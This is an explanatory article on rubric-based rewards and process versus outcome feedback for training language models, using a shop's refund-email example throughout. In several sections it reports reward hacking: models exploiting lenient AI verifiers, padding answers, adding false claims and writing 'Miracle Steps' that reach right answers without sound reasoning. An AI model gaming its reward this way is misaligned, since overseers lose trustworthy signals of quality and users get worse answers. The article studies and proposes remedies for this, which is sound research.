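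A rubric is a list of separate criteria, usually weighted, for judging an output. Many recent rubrics apply to a single prompt. The criterion "the reply promises a refund of £4.95" suits only one of the emails the shop receives, but it is much easier to check than "the reply is accurate", which suits them all. A verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the output meets each criterion. In training, the verifier is usually a language model, because one training run can require millions of verdicts.

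The verdicts then have to become a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give positive weights to things an output should do and negative weights to things it should not. If g is 1 when the verifier finds that a criterion's description is true of the output and 0 when it isn't, the reward is

R = (Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)) / Σ |w|

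where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ those with negative weights, and Σ all of them. An output therefore earns points for each good thing it does and each bad thing it avoids, and the reward is its share of the available points.

Suppose the shop's rubric has four criteria. Reply A promises the right refund, cites the order and apologises, but invents a policy that the shop refunds delivery charges only once a year. Reply B promises the wrong amount but invents nothing.

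| Criterion | Weight | Points for reply A | Points for reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the right refund | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cites the order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apologises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a policy | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 available | 8 | 7 |

The rewards are 8/12 and 7/12, so training would favour the reply with the invented policy.

The reward is again a single number, so the fault can be as hard to see as in an overall score. A reply that promises the right refund and cites the order, but doesn't apologise and invents a policy, also gets 7/12. Unlike with an overall score, though, the separate verdicts remain on record, so the shop can look up why a reply lost points and change a weight without having anyone judge the replies again.

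A rubric also distinguishes between replies that a pass mark would score the same. The shop's four criteria allow thirteen different totals, while a pass mark allows two, so a group of drafts is less likely to get identical rewards, from which the model would learn nothing. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured this effect with a model that rewrites questions from a public dataset into better search queries. When the reward combined a rubric with an automatic measure of the search results, rewards differed within 44% of groups of eight attempts, compared with 6.5% when the reward was 1 or 0 for finding the answer.

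### Sums, vetoes and minimum standards

In a weighted sum, strengths can compensate for any fault. If the shop considers an invented policy worse than a wrong refund, it could change the weight for an invented policy from −4 to −6, which would give reply A 8/14 and reply B 9/14. With any weight more negative than −8, every honest reply would outscore every reply that invents a policy. At −9, for example, reply A would get 8/17, and even an honest reply that did nothing else right would get 9/17.

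A veto has a similar effect without any tuning. The shop sets the reward to 0 for any reply that invents a policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such a rule for questions about images. They divide criteria into essential and additional ones and score each from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum.

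Vetoes can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If the shop made both the right refund and the absence of invented policies essential, replies A and B would both get 0, and training could not favour either. If only the absence of invented policies were essential, they would get 0 and 7/12, and training would favour the honest reply. Yu and colleagues report that their method beat training on checkable answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 image benchmarks. But the method includes several other changes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the vetoes.

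Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, object to scoring each reply on its own, because the scores then have to mean the same thing across different prompts and judgements. In their method, a language model lists the differences between two replies, writes weighted criteria for them, and rates one reply against the other from −2 to 2 on each criterion. The weighted average of these ratings determines which reply is better. Strengths can still compensate for faults. If reply A rates 2 on the refund, −2 on invented policies and 0 on the rest, the shop's weights give (5 × 2 − 4 × 2)/12, or about 0.17 in A's favour. The system also includes automatic checks on single replies, such as a limit on length, which can act as vetoes.

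### Rubrics as Rewards

A developer can also show a language model the whole rubric and ask for one score, leaving the model to weigh the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with the weighted sum in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, which GPT-4o or o3-mini had written from a reference answer. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. Each criterion was essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

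One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven separate criteria, including applying the formula, recommending the safe dose, and explaining why it is lower. An answer that applied the formula and then recommended all 780 could still earn 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, for the formula and for using the patient's data correctly.

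Asking for one score based on the rubric worked best overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, it led to relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires.

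A further experiment trained the model on some HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

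Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to a plain score raised the result by about 8 points, and using both added about 4 more. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed scoring with a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

The weights made little difference. With all the criteria and their importance labels, the model scored 37.2%. Removing the labels raised the score to 38.8%, while removing only the pitfalls left it unchanged from the full rubric. Only cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria clearly lowered the score, to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the AI-written pitfalls were too vague to help, since writing good ones requires anticipating the mistakes a model is likely to make.

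### Who writes the criteria

The table suggests that an AI model can write criteria about as well as physicians if it has a good answer to work from, but someone still has to supply that answer. For HealthBench, clinicians had to write some 48,000 criteria. Bansal and colleagues show how to use less expert time. Their experts graded about 100 rewritten queries from 0 to 2 and explained each grade under four headings, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and numbers in the question. The researchers turned these headings into four weighted criteria for an AI judge and, before training, checked that the judge's scores ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had. The shop could do the same with 100 graded replies, though some of its criteria would depend on who will read the reply.

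Criteria written before training can also stop being useful. Once every draft apologises, the apology criterion adds the same point to each and no longer affects what the model learns. In *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models revise the rubric during training. At each step, one model examines the new outputs for signs of reward hacking, flaws in the criteria and skills that need work. Another summarises these findings, looks up records of similar problems and earlier revisions, and then adds, rewords, removes, merges, splits or reweights criteria. It can close a loophole found in the outputs, raise a standard that they all meet, or leave the rubric unchanged.

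A small Qwen model trained this way scored 41.6% on GPQA-Diamond and 36.0 on HealthBench, compared with 37.6% and 31.2 for Rubrics as Rewards. To find out why, Wu and colleagues compared several ways of using one rubric for all questions in a subject:

| Rubric during training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version throughout | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Revised without access to records | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
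| Final version throughout | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Revised with access to records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Restarting training with the final rubric and keeping it fixed worked almost as well as revising the rubric during training. Most of the gain therefore came from better criteria rather than from the timing of the changes. The revisions used 2.7 million tokens per training step but added only about 5% to the training time because they ran in parallel. The model that examined the outputs could also receive reference answers, which may have contributed to the improvement.

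### How well AI verifiers agree with experts

Even good criteria help only if the verifier applies them correctly. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which links criteria to steps of an argument, reports that its AI verifier and two of the paper's authors agreed on 89.3% of 664 criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, an AI verifier's kappa was 0.69 with one human grader and 0.64 with another, while the two graders' kappa with each other was 0.82. Most of the verifier's errors were lenient. Such errors do little harm when ranking models, but a model in training gets rewarded for whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

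AI judges agree with people more on criteria that are easy to check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five AI judges and three people apply three rubrics to the same answers to questions about culture. On the most checkable rubric, agreement between the AI judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On the two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges came closest to human raters on criteria about something visible in the text. They did worse on criteria whose meaning seemed to depend on the raters' background knowledge, such as what counts as a good essay among language learners. An AI verifier should therefore be better at judging "cites the order" than "is friendlier than our usual replies".

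AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that wording a rubric more clearly increased agreement among AI judges but not their agreement with people. The summary study found that two AI judges were much closer to the experts than the crowd workers were on three criteria, but agreed with the experts less than chance on fluency. Simple classifiers using the judges' internal activations predicted the experts' fluency ratings fairly well, so the activations contained information about fluency that the judges' scores didn't reflect.

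Mahmoud and colleagues checked several verifiers against medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally, so a verifier can't score well by passing everything. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, scored about 80 out of 100 in both fields, as did GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored a few points lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the difference had a large effect in training.

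### When the verifier makes mistakes

Reward hacking means getting reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure. Suppose the verifier accepts "I have looked into your order" as citing the order. In a one-off test, this error would only make the results slightly less accurate. In training, every draft with that phrase gets two unearned points, so the phrase becomes more common, and the model can get those points without learning to cite orders.

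Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress is of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were reference judges that applied the same rubrics but did not influence training.

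Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. They calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three reference judges rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

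By the end of training with the weak verifier, most of what the model had newly learned was how to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The model's reward kept rising while the reference judges' scores levelled off. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so a larger model doesn't solve the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues call these shares conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if all three judges reject it. But the judges' unanimous verdict matched the human experts no better than a single judge's did, at about 80 out of 100, so some of the rejected credits were probably correct. This matters most for the strong verifier, which agreed with the experts about as well as the reference judges did and could have been right in some of the disputed cases.

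Training with the weak verifier still improved the model. Its score on HealthBench, graded by a different model, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. These results suggest that the HealthBench gains in Rubrics as Rewards, which used GPT-4o-mini both to train its models and to score them in its main comparison, may be overstated but are probably at least partly real. Its gains on multiple-choice science questions don't depend on a lenient judge.

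The verifiers' 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the output met only part of the criterion. For example, a criterion might require an apology and the order number, and the verifier accepts a reply that only apologises.
- In 34.6%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the output had stated it. A reply says "we will put this right", and the verifier gives credit for promising a refund.
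- In 29.4%, the verifier matched too loosely. It accepts store credit where the criterion requires a refund to the customer's card, or any mention of refunds where it requires a particular amount.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training. AI models sorted the errors using explanations written by GPT-5.4, one of the reference judges.

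### When the rubric leaves something out

A model can also exploit a rubric that the verifier applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 500 prompts. The three reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

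The judges without rubrics also rated five qualities and the whole answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

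One weakness of the comparison is that the judges without rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. These standards are reasonable, but they penalized the habits that the trained model had picked up. The comparison also included no human judges. The effect was much smaller on HealthBench, where criteria about what to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the idea that unbalanced rubrics were to blame, but the prompts also differed, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the idea by rebalancing the rubrics and retraining.

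### What the proposed remedies repair

A stronger verifier corrects wrong verdicts, but it takes more compute and can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Where exact checks are possible, they correct wrong verdicts with less compute. In Yu and colleagues' method, a language model extracts a value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For the shop, the model would copy the refund amount and the program would check it against the shop's records, so "we will put this right" could no longer pass. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should likewise prevent credit for meeting only part of it.

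Other remedies make it harder to rely on any single criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that a shortcut that satisfies a criterion such as "well organised" is rewarded at every training step, on every prompt with that criterion. At each step, their method ignores a random selection of the criteria, the same ones for every draft in a group, and calculates the reward from the rest. The method can also drop criteria together if they test for nearly the same thing. If three such criteria were instead dropped independently, each with a 50% chance, all three would be ignored only 12.5% of the time.

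In the tests, GPT-4o-mini again provided the rewards, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results. Late in training, ignoring about half of the criteria raised the average score Claude gave from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it. In science, the score without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so ending that run at its peak would have been better than continuing with dropout. The shop would also want to exempt its rule against invented policies from dropout, since reply A would get full marks on any step that ignored the rule.

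Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, add criteria one at a time instead. When they trained a model to write stories using a single criterion, it kept improving on that criterion, but the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. They therefore introduce a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the reward by comparing pairs of drafts on each criterion. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

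The comparisons contributed more to this result than the gradual introduction of criteria. On one writing test, the trained model beat the original in 57.5% of cases with ordinary rubric scores, 69.6% with comparisons alone and 73.9% with both changes. On HealthBench, gradually adding criteria mattered more. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria are easier to check, so comparing drafts has less advantage over scoring them one by one.

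Neither method adds criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses this by repairing defects in rubrics before training starts, and AMARIS can add criteria when a new fault appears. For example, the shop could add a penalty for irrelevant content once it noticed that replies were getting longer.

Developers also need to notice when hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a verifier known biases to study how a model comes to exploit them and to test whether an automatic detector finds the exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those answers would be without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted.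 In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising almost to the end.

This check can show when a model has stopped improving on the rubric, but not whether the rubric covers the right qualities. To test that, the shop would have to show employees replies from before and after training, without the rubric, and ask which they would rather send.

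## Feedback on reasoning

Suppose a shop owes a customer a 25% refund on an £80 order, which is £20. A model that misreads the figures and calculates 20% of £100 also gets £20. A program that checks the refund against the shop's records would accept it, and an employee who reads only the reply would find nothing wrong. The mistake appears only in the working, the steps that many models write out before they answer.

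Outcome feedback scores only the final result, while process feedback scores the steps that led to it. Suppose the model writes four drafts and training subtracts the mean reward, as before. Every step in a draft then gets the same training signal under outcome feedback, but a separate one under process feedback.

| Working | Outcome feedback | Process feedback: reading the figures | Process feedback: arithmetic |
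|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of £80 is £20 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 20% of £100 is £20 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 25% of £80 is £25 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| 25% of £100 is £25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

With outcome feedback, reading the figures correctly gets +0.5 in one draft and −0.5 in another, and so does misreading them. On average, the feedback on these four drafts doesn't make correct reading more likely. Process feedback reinforces correct reading in both drafts where it occurs.

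Models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In an example from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It gave the right answer, 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". For *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, a language model judged every step of 1,000 Qwen3-8B solutions to mathematics problems. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with wrong answers. These figures are approximate because the judge missed some mistakes. It found none in 18 of the solutions with wrong answers.

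Over many different orders, though, misreading the figures usually produces the wrong refund. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let p be the share of drafts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound draft reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. The mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it leaves an average of

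(1 − p)(α − β) for sound drafts and −p(α − β) for unsound ones

If p is 0.4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, these are +0.36 and −0.24. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though each lucky draft still gets +0.46. The theorem requires α to be greater than β, and the effect shrinks as the two get closer. If every order in the training data cost £80 and had a 25% refund, a model could write "£20" without reading anything. Then β would be 1, and outcome feedback couldn't favour sound reasoning.

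### Where the marks on steps come from

The most direct source of feedback on reasoning is people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered cases such as a valid but misleading step. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first mistake in a solution. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

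Such labels can train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one step falls to 0.3, the score drops to 0.25.

Human labels are expensive, and Tayal and colleagues note that step-level feedback is hard to define when it is unclear what makes an intermediate step correct. For example, a person can easily tell whether "25% of £80" is the right first step in calculating a refund, but would find it much harder to identify the right first step in writing an apology.

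Another approach estimates a step's value without asking anyone about the step. The model continues from that point many times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Suppose it tries ten continuations from each of three first steps:

| First step | Continuations that reach £20 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is 25% of £80 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| The refund is 25% of £100 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
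| The refund is 20% of £100 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

The method flags the second step but gives the third the same value as the first. It measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, so, like outcome feedback, it misses mistakes that happen to lead there. The estimates are also noisy. With ten continuations, a value near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, and halving that error takes forty continuations.

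The advantage of labelling steps automatically is scale. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) produced 1.5 million step labels from 12,000 problems by running continuations from partial solutions. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids running continuations for every step by training a model on final results to predict the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. A sharp fall in the predicted chance after a new step marks that step as a likely error.

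A third approach has a model write out a check of each step before giving its verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies this to tasks in which a model looks up information as it reasons. Its checker assesses whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. The refund example needs the second check because "The order came to £100, so 20% is £20" is logical, and only comparing it with the order reveals the mistake.

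Written checks may also work better on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which process reward models typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in the standard datasets, while language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback on a language task. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One version of the model, starting from a prompt with five worked examples, was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Another learned to imitate complete human-written solutions, a form of process feedback. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by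 majority vote or with one of two reward models. The outcome reward model was trained on final answers, and the process reward model on human marks on 1,560 solutions.

Besides wrong answers, the researchers measured how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step, according to human raters.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
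| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. The last column is imprecise because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

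The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model. Its predictions agreed more often with human labels for individual steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is less likely to make the result wrong.

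Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a clear advantage for process feedback. They used models based on GPT-4 and MATH, a much harder set of competition problems. They used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions to a problem, not to train the model that wrote them, and a program checked the final answer. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the outcome reward model's percentage. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

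This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The people labelling steps had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model rated highly, since these were the most informative to label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with labels on either the steps or the whole solutions. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data. Labels on whole solutions worked better when they came from the large reward model than from a check of the final answer, presumably because the large model rejected some solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

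Lightman and colleagues attribute the different conclusions mainly to scale. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, about an eightieth as many as Lightman and colleagues. In the smaller OpenAI experiment, too, a little process feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and process feedback did better as the data grew. Harder problems probably also contributed, because when nearly every solution contains a mistake, learning that a solution is wrong provides little information, while learning where it went wrong is still useful. The two groups also agree more than their main conclusions suggest, since Uesato and colleagues found that process feedback made the steps more accurate, and Lightman and colleagues' tests didn't grade the steps.

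### Newer comparisons

Both experiments predate most of today's reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The largest recent gain comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the ways a model reaches right answers by unsound reasoning. In one, a bad method gives the right answer by numerical coincidence, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. In another, called a "Miracle Step", the model abruptly writes the correct result after a muddled or failed attempt, without deriving it.

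To penalise such steps, Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as whether each step in the argument is justified. They trained a small reward model to score whole solutions against these rubrics from 0 to 10. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems with these scores as the reward, and another with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested both on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 1,024 attempts at each problem.

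| Reward in training | Problems with a right answer | Problems with a right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Across the tests, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and had more steps where a mistake could occur.

Some of this improvement may come from Gemini's mathematical knowledge, which reached the model through the rubrics and the scores. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with having Gemini score solutions directly. Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was sound in the tests, although a manual check found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. A model's performance over 1,024 attempts matters less to a business that sends out the first draft.

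*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* keeps the reward for the final answer and adds a score for each step, based on the rubric criteria that concern it. Training then compares the step's score with those of the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem. The average accuracy on six mathematics tests was:

| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
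| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Final answer plus rubric scores for steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Most of the gain over outcome feedback appeared only when the rubric scores applied to individual steps. Scoring whole solutions also encouraged padding. On one competition, the smaller model's solutions contained an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases after training with whole-solution scores, compared with 14.8 with step-level scores and 0.9 before training. A weakness of step-level scoring is that step 2 of one solution may do something quite different from step 2 of another, so comparing their scores means little.

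Process feedback can also improve answers while making the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Rewarding the share of steps that matched calculations in a reference solution led to 63.7% accuracy, against 53.8% for rewarding the final answer. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model. The process-trained model had learned to produce matching calculations one at a time, and these often contradicted each other. A reward weighted 90% towards process and 10% towards outcome led to 60% well-formed solutions and 61.1% accuracy. With the weights reversed, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with outcome feedback alone. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the design of the process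 reward, which did not depend on whether the steps formed an argument.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of splitting solutions into steps and scored the steps with AI judges, rules and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards helped with any of the three model sizes or on either dataset. The methods that seemed plausible for linear algebra were very different from those that logic problems needed.

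Wrong solutions can earn credit for steps that look good. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits this problem by comparing wrong solutions only with each other. If three wrong solutions have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, subtracting their mean gives bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Training can still favour the most promising wrong solution, but the bonuses sum to zero, so fluent steps don't raise the total reward for wrong solutions as a group.

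### Where outcome feedback has been enough

The best-known success of outcome feedback is DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model was rewarded only for correct final answers, code that passed its tests, and putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no examples of how to reason, but the model's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

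DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because models in large-scale training tend to exploit them. It had tried process reward models early in the project, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek dropped them because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Outcome feedback had drawbacks too: R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

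The AIME score counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure whether the reasoning became sounder. Wen and colleagues examined this in another model, which a different group had trained on outcomes. They counted a right answer only if an AI judge found its reasoning correct, and found that training had improved the results at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This is compatible with Mang and colleagues' findings, because outcome feedback can improve a model's reasoning compared with no such training, while rubrics that penalise unsound steps improve it further.

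Theory also suggests that process feedback is less essential than it seems. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the training data cover the relevant possibilities well, learning from outcomes instead of steps multiplies the data needed by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. That factor can still matter in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 20-step task could need 400 times as much data.

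A model can learn to check reasoning steps from feedback on outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes its thoughts about a solution, then predicts whether the answer is right, and is rewarded only for the prediction. If the answer depends closely on whether the steps are correct, the model's thoughts must contain information about the steps for its predictions to be accurate, but this may not be necessary if the dependence is weak.

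Mathematics is therefore a favourable case, as Uesato and colleagues point out. If the shop used customers' satisfaction ratings as its outcome, a model could get high ratings by promising refunds that the shop doesn't owe. Bad reasoning would then produce better outcomes than good reasoning, and outcome feedback would reinforce it. It is less clear whether process feedback carries over to such tasks. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether models that learn from marked steps in mathematics can recognise errors in medicine or law.

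### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics is one area where developers can get reliable feedback on every step. Each line of a proof written in a formal language has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program checks every line. *Step-Wise Formal Verification* gives a small example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, then assumes B, and repeats A from the first line. This shows that B implies A given only the assumption A, which completes the proof.

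The checker needs no reference proof. For example, one can prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² by showing that each new odd number takes the total from one square to the next, or by noting that the n numbers average n. Both proofs pass when written out formally. A theorem can have many valid proofs, just as an email can have many valid replies, but each proof can be judged as clearly as a choice of category. The checker rejects a Miracle Step even if its conclusion is true, and it can report the line where the proof failed, so it provides both outcome and process feedback.

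Researchers are now extending this kind of feedback to other reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work from the same year by Kamoi and colleagues, who used formal verification tools instead of human labels to train models that check individual steps. In the paper's own method, a program checks each operation against its declared input and output types. In the shop example, a step that should produce an amount in pounds would fail if it produced a percentage. This check is exact and needs no labelled steps, but a step that mistakenly calculated 20% of £100 would pass, because £20 is an amount in pounds.

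Even a complete proof can leave a similar gap, because the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what people meant. If the shop's policy excludes delivery charges from refunds and the formal version includes them, a valid proof can establish the wrong amount. The checker also doesn't measure clarity or insight. It accepts a proof with a hundred needless lines, and it doesn't distinguish a proof that works through a thousand cases from one that explains why they all have the same result. Developers still need people's judgements to make proofs clearer or more illuminating.

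### Valid but unusual routes

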